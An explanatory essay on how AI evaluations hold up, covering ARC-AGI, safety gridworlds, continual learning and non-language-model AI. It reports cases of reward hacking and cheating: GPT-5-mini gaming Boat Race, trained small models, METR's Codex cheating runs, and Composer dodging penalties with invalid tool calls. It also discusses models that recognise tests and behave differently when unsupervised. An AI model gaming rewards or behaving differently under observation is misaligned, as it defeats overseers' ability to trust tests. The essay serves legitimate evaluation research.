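In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview scored 76% with limited compute and 88% with far more. *ARC-AGI-2* estimates that the first run cost $200 per puzzle and the second $20,000. OpenAI never sold this version, so both estimates depend on an assumed price.

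The hidden set had 100 puzzles, so the extra compute produced 12 more correct answers, at an estimated cost of about $165,000 each. A score of 88% alone would not show this cost, or distinguish a system that finds the rule quickly from one that tries thousands of ideas. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots every score against cost per task. This fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency. Cost can also be measured for a program that searches through grid operations and never produces a token.

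According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI said it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30% of all 100. ARC Prize left the high-effort result off the leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first were also the ones it was most likely to solve.

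### Harder puzzles, then games

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several steps. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The released o3 scored under 3%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% and that four teams passed 85% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026).

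Very different systems can still attempt these puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program from 2026 with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, returned to something like the method of 2020, except that a language model wrote the candidate programs. That system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard.

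The high scores may not measure what Chollet intended, though. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the leading models have probably been trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers planned it. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or which colour each number stood for. Hiding the test puzzles stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them.

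*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, as the first major change to the ARC format since 2019. It consists of turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

The score compares the number of actions the AI used with a human baseline:

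level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

Later levels count more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an AI finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%. An AI that matched the baseline on the same three levels would get 40%.

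This rule is less neutral than the one for the puzzles. In the 2025 preview, the number of actions only broke ties between systems that had finished the same number of levels, and a program could take up to 96,000 steps in one game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The final version stops a system once it has taken five times as many actions as humans take, so a program that explores blindly gets almost nothing, even if it would eventually have won. ARC Prize intended this because it regards wasted actions as a lack of intelligence.

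At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The standings have since changed completely:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard harness, a model carries only the notes it chose to write from one turn to the next. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July how much this mattered for GPT-5.6. ARC Prize originally held that official scores should use no harness, since a generally intelligent system would not need special help. It now publishes both scores and says that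 they measure different things. The higher score depends partly on preserved reasoning that the provider can inspect but testers can't.

More reasoning also cost less here, unlike in most of the tests in AISI's study. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the standard harness, the model scored 38.6% at medium effort for about $48,000 and 62.7% at maximum effort for about $26,000. It made fewer moves at maximum effort, and every move costs money. Both runs cost well over the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows.

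### Games for agents that learn by playing

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave researchers a common interface to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. At each step the agent receives the screen, chooses a joystick move and gets a reward based on the game's score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) says the games are attractive because they vary a lot, people find them challenging, and their designers had no stake in AI research and so didn't shape them to suit a favourite method. By 2017, most publications on reinforcement learning used them, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

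An agent typically started with no knowledge of a game and trained on the game itself. DQN, the best-known Atari agent from the AI company DeepMind, played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days. A high score was evidence that the learning method worked. Researchers had little interest in the finished agent, which could play only one game.

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) used the same kind of agent to study safety. Each of its environments is a small grid that presents one safety problem. The agent learns from a visible reward, and a performance function hidden from the agent measures how well it does what the designers want.

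In one of the nine environments, a box blocks the direct way to the goal. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), pushing the box straight ahead earns 45 points of visible reward but leaves it permanently stuck in a corner, while a detour that avoids this earns 43. An agent that maximises visible reward will therefore trap the box, but a hidden penalty of 10 points lowers its performance to 35, below the detour's 43. Another environment, Boat Race, rewards the agent for crossing arrows on a circular track. The designers want the agent to complete laps, but it can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow.

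### Where language models did not fit

A language model has finished most of its learning before it reaches the test, which causes trouble in every part of these evaluations:

| Part | In the original tests | With a pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Games the agent has never met | Still usable, but the model may have read about them |
| Interface | An image or a grid of numbers at every step | Someone has to turn the grid into text, and every move takes a slow, costly response |
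| Scoring | Reward, plus hidden performance in the gridworlds | Still works, but describes one finished model and not a learning method |
| Elicitation | Long training in the game | A prompt |
| Access | Researchers can retrain their own agent at will | Outsiders usually can't retrain the leading models |

Elicitation is the most serious of these. Researchers trained an agent both to find out what it could do and to study the training process itself. Without training, a gridworld no longer shows whether a learning method will cause an agent to drift toward the wrong goal.

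Still, at least one group has put the gridworlds back to work. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted all nine for language models. The original software could already draw its boards with letters and symbols, so they used that version as the prompt. They shortened each episode to 50 steps to save computation and told the models which moves were available, but not what the goal was. The results for Boat Race, averaged over 100 episodes, were:

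| Model | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In an episode the researchers examined closely, GPT-5-mini went back and forth over one arrow and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. The averages alone would not have shown this, because gaming the reward should produce a high visible reward with low performance, but GPT-5-mini's visible reward was the lower of the two.

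Some of the bad results may come from confusion about the goal. An agent in 2017 had thousands of episodes to find out what earned reward, whereas these models had to guess from a drawing of the board. Çağatan and Zhao object that the Instruct model did worse than the Thinking model even when they told it the goal, but telling it the goal raised its performance by 31 points, more than half of the 57-point gap between the two models.

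Two other environments ran properly but measured the wrong thing. In Safe Interruptibility, an agent should not try to avoid a cell, marked "I", that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum because it interpreted the "I" as an item to collect and walked into it. The letter would have been an arbitrary symbol to a 2017 agent, but a language model associates letters with meanings they have in games. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut incurs a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present, so the test can catch agents that misbehave when unsupervised. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so their low scores did not reflect the behaviour the environment was meant to detect.

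Çağatan and Zhao also restored the original procedure by training small downloadable models inside the environments, with the method DeepSeek had used for R1, and the old test then worked as its designers intended. In Boat Race, models with 7 and 14 billion weights learned to collect about 22 points of visible reward while their hidden performance ended near zero. There was no such gap before the training. The developers of the proprietary models do not let outsiders train them this way, so outside researchers cannot run this experiment on them.

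Games are still used as tests. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 has beaten Pokémon FireRed, and ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games with simple controls and no instructions, much like Atari games to someone who has never played them. Conversely, *ARCLE* (2024) turned an existing test, the ARC puzzles, into an environment for reinforcement learning.

### Concepts, tasks and code

The ideas behind the gridworlds have lasted much better than the boards. When METR lowered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon because the model had cheated in 14 runs, it was separating a visible score from the result it wanted, as Boat Race does. The worry behind Absent Supervisor is close to the current worry about models that recognise a test. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gave language agents five of the original gridworlds, then rebuilt the same five problems without the boards,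 as office and programming work such as moving a database or reviewing documents for compliance.

Researchers have used the same type of ARC-AGI puzzle, and in many cases the same puzzle, to test brute-force search programs, networks that retrain themselves on each puzzle, chat models and reasoning models. The step from search programs to language models was much larger than the step from GPT-4o to o1, so ARC-AGI is better evidence for the robust position than anything in the record of reasoning models alone.

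Several features of the puzzles probably helped. Each puzzle contains the examples a solver needs to learn from, so it doesn't matter whether a system did its other learning beforehand. The grids are small enough to write out as text, although Chollet designed them to avoid language. Exact answers make scoring easy. People have solved the puzzles too, so a tester can interpret a new system's score without comparing it with older AI. The Atari games share some of these advantages, including easy scoring and human players, but in their standard use a system learned the games during the test. Once developers moved most of the learning into pretraining, how well a system could learn that way became much less interesting.

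Money and upkeep may explain why the ARC puzzles lasted as much as their design does. ARC Prize offered over $1 million in its 2024 contest and has released new versions as the old ones stopped being useful. It plans a fourth, on inventing new ideas, for early 2027, according to Faisal. The gridworlds might have lasted as well if somebody had kept extending them. The puzzles' record is also limited as evidence about safety testing, because they measure an ability, which a system can show by giving the right answer. The gridworlds tested how an agent behaves and why. The language models' scores on them looked valid, but the researchers could interpret those scores only by reading the models' actions and reasoning.

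## AI that keeps learning after it has been tested

Unlike the researchers who used Atari games to study learning, testers of reasoning models want to predict how a finished product will behave, so they need to test the same model that people use. They can do this because developers fix a model's weights before release. o1 and R1 changed how a model reaches an answer, but their weights were still fixed before release, so their record contains no evidence about how well tests would work if a model's weights kept changing after testing.

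The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) describes how developers now train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. They update their models in separate steps, and a tester can examine each new version. With continual learning, the weights keep changing while people use the system, so the tester's report soon stops describing the model in use. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many techniques for aligning AI, as well as for evaluating it, assume a single static base model.

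The best programs in the 2024 ARC contest also changed their own weights, but they did so using examples included in the test, whereas a released assistant would learn from whatever its users gave it.

### A coding assistant six months later

The Oxford essay imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known software flaws, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. The test results could go out of date in three ways:

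- CodeBot becomes more capable. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them.
- Its refusals weaken. Users who object to a refusal often have a good reason, for instance because a company has hired them to test its security. If training rewards satisfied users, CodeBot learns to give in more often, although nobody has attacked it.
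- It learns to recognise tests from their formal wording or systematic probing, and is more careful in them. Some current models already recognise tests, but CodeBot could get better at it after the testers have left.

Forgetting could also weaken CodeBot's refusals. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. CodeBot stores what it learns from users in the same weights that were trained to make it refuse, and nothing prevents the new learning from overwriting the effects of that training.

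### Changed weights and stored memory

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes learning that changes a model's weights from memory. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it looks up stored text and its weights stay the same. An operator can delete a harmful document from memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful behavior from the weights.

The distinction between changing a model's weights and storing its experience is useful for deciding how to repair a system, but less useful for deciding whether an old test result still applies. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that was given strategies distilled from its own earlier work while its weights stayed the same. Its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026)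 reports that agents became less safe even when they learned from harmless experience. Storing examples of refusals helped, but the agents then refused too much.

Products already store memories of this general kind. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Notes on a user's preferences may be much less risky than strategies distilled from past tasks. Still, an agent tested with an empty memory already differs slightly from the one a long-time user has.

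### How long a result stays valid

An invented example shows what retesting would involve. Suppose CodeBot refuses 99% of harmful requests when it is released, the rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a day, and the regulator tolerates a drop of 3 points:

retesting interval = tolerance / daily drift = 3 / 0.1 = 30 days

After 30 days CodeBot refuses 96% of harmful requests. Its compliance rate has risen from 1% to 4%, so a determined user now succeeds four times as often. The retest has to be large enough to detect this change. With 100 harmful requests, a model with a 4% compliance rate still has about a 9% chance of complying with no more than one, which would look like no drift.

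The 30-day retest interval depends on steady drift. Suppose the average drift over 60 days is the same, but the whole 6-point drop happens between day 30 and day 40. CodeBot passes the day 30 retest with its original 99%, but the drop exceeds the tolerance on day 35 and stays above it until the next retest on day 60.

Drift that differs between users is worse. Suppose each customer has a separate copy. Nine tenths of the copies do not drift, and the rest lose 1 point a day, so the average loss is again 0.1 points a day. The drifting copies reach the limit after 3 days. By day 30 they refuse only 69% of harmful requests, although the average over all copies is still 96%. A tester who examines one copy chosen at random has a 90% chance of seeing no change. The regulator would therefore have to find the fastest-drifting copy and base the interval on it.

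### Retesting snapshots

Defenders of black-box tests reasonably reply that a tester can save a snapshot of the weights at any moment and run the old test harness on it. The snapshot is an ordinary fixed model, and the test does not depend on how the model got its weights.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already works roughly this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its model Composer on users' reactions. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs its test suites on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The whole cycle can take as little as five hours.

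Composer also developed two habits that Cursor did not want. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues caught this second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. Neither habit was dangerous, but both arose as side effects of a reward for pleasing users, much like CodeBot's hypothetical refusals in the Oxford essay.

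Frequent retests can miss slow drift if testers compare each snapshot only with the one before. At 0.1 points a day, CodeBot would lose about 0.02 points per five-hour cycle, which is too little to notice, but after 144 cycles the loss would reach the full 3-point tolerance. Testers also need to compare each snapshot with the version they originally approved. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of large models, recommends using a broad set of benchmarks to measure change from the starting version, including in abilities that nobody meant to change.

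An average can also hide changes that cancel out. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes measuring drift as the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions:

*D* = share of requests for which outcome(old version) ≠ outcome(new version)

The outcome is a type of response, such as an answer or a refusal. Suppose the old version refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests. The new version complies with 12 that the old one refused and refuses 7 that the old one answered. The refusal rate falls by half a point, to 98.5%, but the outcome changed on 19 requests, so *D* is 1.9% and the tester can inspect those 19. *D* misses changes in what an answer contains, so *RADE* pairs it with checks for correctness. *RADE* also calls for new requests alongside the fixed set.

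### Copies, costs and tests that teach

Retesting is feasible for Cursor because Composer's users share one current version. But Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, and each would need its own tests. AISI paid about $10 for a long run. At that rate, one pass through its 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $710. That is cheap for one model, but testing 10,000 customers' versions once a month would cost about $7 million each time.

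Expert time is harder to increase. METR had a draft report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten days after it first got access to the model. Cursor's schedule allows up to 48 versions in that time. An automatic test suite can keep up with that pace, but METR could not read reasoning traces and question the developer that quickly.

The tests can also change the system. If a model learns from every conversation, it learns from test sessions too, and it may get better at passing the tests without becoming safer. A developer can prevent this by testing a snapshot with learning turned off, but an outside tester with access only to the public service cannot. Testing a snapshot also does not show what the model will learn next.

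### What the proposed remedies would need

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four remedies, and says that none of them is fully developed.

Drift limits would require a new evaluation whenever a released model moved more than a set distance from the version that testers approved. Choosing how to measure that distance is difficult. Distance between weights is easy to calculate, and *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to limit it exactly. Developers often round a model's weights to a small set of values to save memory. If the permitted values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a weight stored as 0.2 can move anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25 and still round to 0.2. The method stores new knowledge in changes that stay within this range. Rounding the updated weights therefore gives back the original file, and an operator can remove the update by subtracting it.

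Liu and colleagues regard loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of learning after release. Their method restores the certified version but does not certify the updated one, and they do not claim that old test results apply to it. In one sequence of updates, the first alone lowered the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, by 8.2 points. In another case, training left the model barely able to predict text, even though every weight was within its limits.

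Limits on measured behaviour avoid this problem but run into another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that no black-box test can guarantee how a model will behave after even one harmless update. A toy network that multiplies its input by two weights shows why:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the update | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output for an input of 1 | 1 | 1 |
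| Weights after one training step towards an output of 2 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 10.01 and 1.1 |
| Output after the update | 1.21 | 11.01 |

At first, the networks give the same output for every input, so no black-box test can tell them apart. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other, here with a factor of 0.1. B's large first weight therefore causes a big jump in its second, and the same training pushes B's output far past the target.

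The researchers then built a fragile version of a small Llama model. It responded safely to 95% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, but to only 8.5% after a single update on 32 harmless examples. The ordinary Llama stayed at about 97%. Bakman and colleagues had to train in this fragility deliberately and do not know whether it ever arises on its own. An update on mathematics problems barely triggered it. Their proof rules out a guarantee given in advance, but testing the fragile model after the update would have revealed the failure immediately. This supports testing each update before release, as Cursor does.

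Update logs would record what a model learned and when, so that investigators could trace a change in behaviour to its cause. They would be more useful for explaining harm than for preventing it. For a system like Composer, investigators would have to connect billions of tokens of user interactions to small changes in all the weights, and the developer would probably have to keep customers' private code for longer than the customers would like.

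The third remedy separates stable components, which contain the safety behaviour, from components that keep learning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) partly does this by adding a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as a popular workaround that handles small updates but not larger ones. Each response depends on both sets of weights, so training the new ones can still change the model's behaviour. To separate safety behaviour properly, developers would have to know which parts of the network produce it. The Oxford essay expresses hope that researchers will learn to check whether the mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but current methods for studying a network's internals rely on the network staying unchanged. Such a check would also no longer be a black-box test, because it would examine those internals.

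Continuous certification would replace one-time approval with constant monitoring by a regulator. Auditors would need ongoing access to the training data, the updates and the current weights. METR's team at Anthropic is perhaps the closest existing arrangement, but it covers only one company and depends on that company's consent. A simpler step, also in the Oxford essay, would be to state in every test report how long its results remain valid.

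### How close continual learning is

In January 2026 the Oxford essay judged continual learning in leading models to be "pretty far" off by the standards of AI. Composer's five-hour cycle is the closest thing in wide use, but it produces a rapid series of fixed versions. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June, explains that such systems learn the same things for everyone because updating weights takes a great deal of data. Cursor's older model, Tab, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same goal of predicting which edits users will accept. One person's work provides far too little data, and the essay reported no known released model that learned different things for different users.

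Researchers disagree about whether this will change soon. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that existing techniques may already be enough if they scale. In September, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra still treated continual learning as unsolved, and as a possible reason for AI progress to disappoint over the next decade (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Developers may also not need continual learning if models become able to hold months of work in context without changing their weights.

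The Dwarkesh Podcast essay nevertheless describes a different situation by the end of 2027. An AI works with someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or down, and the shared model incorporates what it learned from the successful weeks. Most improvement would then come after release. Testers could still examine snapshots of the shared model, but they could do much less about models that learn on a user's own device. *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026) studied this kind of learning with two small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. The approach is attractive partly because the user's data never leaves the device. However, the changed weights would stay there too, and outside testers couldn't examine them unless users agreed to share them.

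## AI that is not a language model or does not reason in text

A language model that keeps learning still takes written questions, so testers can run their old tests on each snapshot. In 2026, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong asked whether work on making language models safe would still be useful if the first AI capable of taking over the world were not a language model. The researcher took the boldest version of the robust position, arguing that black-box evaluations and the software for running them "transfer to non-LLM AIs without modification" (LLM stands for large language model).

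### What is supposed to transfer

The researcher makes the familiar argument that black-box tests need only a system's inputs and outputs. This argument is applied to tests for dangerous abilities, misaligned behaviour and pretending to be aligned, and to tools such as Petri, in which AI agents question a model automatically. The researcher admits that the point may be obvious.

Much depends on what counts as a different kind of AI. The researcher defines language-model AI by its training, which starts with large amounts of data about the world, including text, and continues with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. The alternatives, starting with the most familiar, are:

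- a language model that gains most of its abilities by adding to a store of memories
- a hybrid that gets much of its ability from a symbolic system, such as a program that applies logical rules
- AI that learns to pursue goals before it has a broad understanding of the world
- a group of agents far more capable than any of its members
- a system that other AIs build with great care, for instance by editing its weights to teach it law

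The researcher also assumes that the new system is at least as capable as current models but not wildly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do specific things.

These assumptions make the claim easier to defend. A language model with a large memory can obviously take tests made for language models, and so can a group of language-model agents. A model that reasoned in numbers instead of words would still count as a language model under this definition, although testers would have no reasoning trace to read.

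The researcher also raises the main objection, that a questionnaire that reliably identifies sycophantic language models (ones that tell people what they want to hear) might predict nothing about another kind of AI. The test would still run, but it would have lost its construct validity, meaning it would no longer measure what it was designed to measure. The researcher finds some hope in the natural representation hypothesis, the idea that different AIs trained on the same world end up with similar internal concepts. If so, their behaviour may also generalise to new situations in similar ways.

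Four proposals for future AI give this disagreement something definite to work on.

### Reasoning in numbers

Latent reasoning would change current models the least. The model would pass the long list of numbers its last layer produces directly back to its early layers, instead of using those numbers to choose a token and then reading that token back in. It would repeat this as many times as the problem needs, and write text only when it has an answer.

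One attraction of reasoning in lists of numbers instead of text is that they can hold far more information than a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the choice of one token conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A list of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 80,000 bits. A network would not use all of that capacity well, but it could keep several half-formed ideas going instead of having to settle on a word. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, consider it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for a machine's reasoning, and expect self-learning systems to find more efficient ones.

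Latent reasoning had not replaced text by late 2026, at least in the models that outsiders had examined closely. AISI could still read models' reasoning in its October investigation. Latent reasoning is slower to train because a network that feeds its internal activations back into itself must finish each step before starting the next, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Text may keep its lead as long as ordinary transformers keep improving.

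Tests of ability would barely need to change for a model that does not reason in text. The model would still read the AIME problem and put 211 in a box, and the harness would no longer have to delete any reasoning. Testers would need a new measure of effort, such as the number of passes through the network, because a token budget would limit only the answer.

The serious loss would be access to a model's reasoning. AISI had grounds to doubt the later Claude models' good behaviour in its simulated security tasks because of what they wrote in their reasoning. Without readable reasoning, AISI would have had only the reassuring scores. Researchers have had some success translating a language model's internal numbers into English, but a tester would need white-box access to do that.

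### Planners that predict the world

Yann LeCun won the Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI.

A world model predicts what will happen next, including what will happen if the system takes a certain action. A planner needs three parts to make use of such predictions. An encoder condenses what the system observes into a summary of the situation. A predictor takes that summary and a possible action and works out the next summary. A cost function rates how undesirable each predicted situation is. The planner tries many sequences of actions inside the model and chooses the cheapest:

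chosen plan = the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ with the lowest *C*(*s*₁) + … + *C*(*s*ₙ), where *s*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the summary after step *t*, *f* is the predictor and *C* is the cost. The system carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. In LeCun's design, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), the predictor learns to forecast the summary of a missing or later part of a video rather than every pixel. It can learn that a branch will sway in the wind without predicting each leaf.

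Suppose a household robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and it chooses the action with the lowest penalty. The penalty is the cup's final distance from the right spot, in centimetres, plus 20 times the chance that the cup breaks. The robot's world model predicts that throwing the cup would land it on the spot but break it half the time, while carrying it would leave it 1 cm off with a 1% chance of breaking it. The penalty is 0 + 10 = 10 for throwing and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 for carrying, so the robot carries the cup. If the developer had set the weight on breakage at 1 instead of 20, then with the same predictions the penalty would be 0.5 for throwing and 1.01 for carrying, and the robot would throw the cup.

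LeCun's company, AMI, has no public product. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion and reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported what JEPA is meant to learn but found current models brittle. In September, AMI's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, described the company as in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

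Other companies use "world model" for something closer to existing AI. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a transformer that takes text, images, video and 3D data and generates scenes from them. The model can help a robot plan, but its main purpose is to generate scenes, not to choose actions.

A planner trained only on video could not read an AIME problem, but a tester could give it a goal in another form, such as an image of the finished state, and check whether it reaches that state. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also involve no language, and they score the player's moves. But the player has to discover the goal, and LeCun's planner needs a cost function before it can plan. Someone would have to supply that function or build a system that can find its own, and the score would then partly measure that person's work.

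### Agents that learn mainly from experience

Silver and Sutton argue that AI trained on human data can't get far beyond what people already know. They want agents to produce their own data by acting and observing the results. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

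The agents they describe would learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation, as today's do. The agents would act through computers, sensors and machines as well as dialogue, and might plan with a world model or reason in a form that people can't read. Their rewards would come from measured results rather than a person's opinion of an action. A health assistant, for instance, could get its reward from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. The user's satisfaction would adjust how the reward combines these measurements.

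Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work on R1 as an early success for this approach. Reasoning models may therefore already be a step toward it, but only a short one because they stop learning before release.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's London company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Three of the six people it hired had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II. Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

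Testers could probably keep many of their computer tasks, since Silver and Sutton expect these agents to use the same screens and programs as people. But the tests would have to run much longer. An agent with a goal many months away may take steps that look pointless or even harmful at first, and a tester who watches for a week can't tell a long-term investment from a mistake. Suppose a test has 20 goals and each takes 90 days. One agent would need almost five years to attempt them in sequence. Twenty copies working in parallel could finish in 90 days, but no sooner, because nobody can rush a drug trial or an improvement in a person's fitness. Silver and Sutton suggest that the slowness of physical experience may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself, and it would slow down testing too.

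A tester would also have to decide how much an agent may learn before scoring it. Testing DeepMind's Atari agent after one day of play and again after the full 38 days would have measured the same design at different stages of learning.

Silver and Sutton see one safety benefit in this adaptability. An agent could notice that its behaviour worries people and change it. If this worked, it would be valuable in ordinary use, but it would make tests harder to interpret. The agent may also respond to the tester's concern, and there might be less concern for it to notice when nobody is testing.

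### Brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, expects that AI will eventually learn and think by the same principles as the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his theory that the brain has two interacting parts, a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that the cortex learns almost everything from scratch, while evolution built the steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem supplies the rewards that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and Byrnes thinks even the desire for justice ultimately comes from these rewards.

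The programmers of a brain-like AI would have to write a reward function to replace the steering system. Nobody knows what reward function would make the AI care whether people live or die. Byrnes describes the rest of the design as a variation on model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. It would combine a world model, like LeCun's, with learning from reward, like Silver and Sutton's. He expects superintelligent AI of this kind in 5 to 25 years, but says it could come earlier or later.

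Byrnes defines such an AI as one that could do any intellectual work that people can do, so any test for people should in principle suit it. He doubts that hard exam questions are enough. He thinks an AI would show more by, for example, founding a company and building it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. This test would be easy to score, but it would take years, and a developer could hardly let an untested AI run a company to find out whether it was safe to release.

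Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, objects to carrying safety results over from language models to brain-like AI. His main reason is that language models owe their competence largely to imitation, whereas a brain-like AI would owe it entirely to reinforcement learning. He writes of language models and agents trained by reinforcement that "you can't extrapolate from one to the other." A language model asked to make sure a file has no memory leaks will not usually delete all the code, although an empty file has no leaks. Byrnes credits imitation for this common-sense obedience and argues that an agent that learned only from reward would have no such protection.

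That distinction may be too sharp, because reasoning models combine both kinds of training. In Çağatan and Zhao's Boat Race experiment, small language models learned to game the reward, which supports Byrnes's view of what reward can do to behaviour. The result also means that testers already have some experience with the problem he describes.

### The five parts compared

The table shows how the five parts of an evaluation apply to the four proposals. Most entries are predictions based on the designs, because outside testers have no brain-like AI, AMI planner or Ineffable agent to test.

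| | Latent reasoning | World-model planner | Experience-trained agent | Brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can it take the same tasks?** | Yes | Physical and on-screen tasks; written exams only if it also handles language | Computer tasks, but long-term goals need new tests | Probably, including tests made for people |
| **Does it use the same interface?** | Yes | Someone may have to translate the task into a goal | Mostly, if it uses a screen and keyboard | Probably, once it has learned a language |
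| **Do the scores mean the same?** | Yes for ability; less certain for conduct | Yes for finished tasks; doubtful for questionnaires | They depend on how long it has learned | Yes for ability; little basis for conduct |
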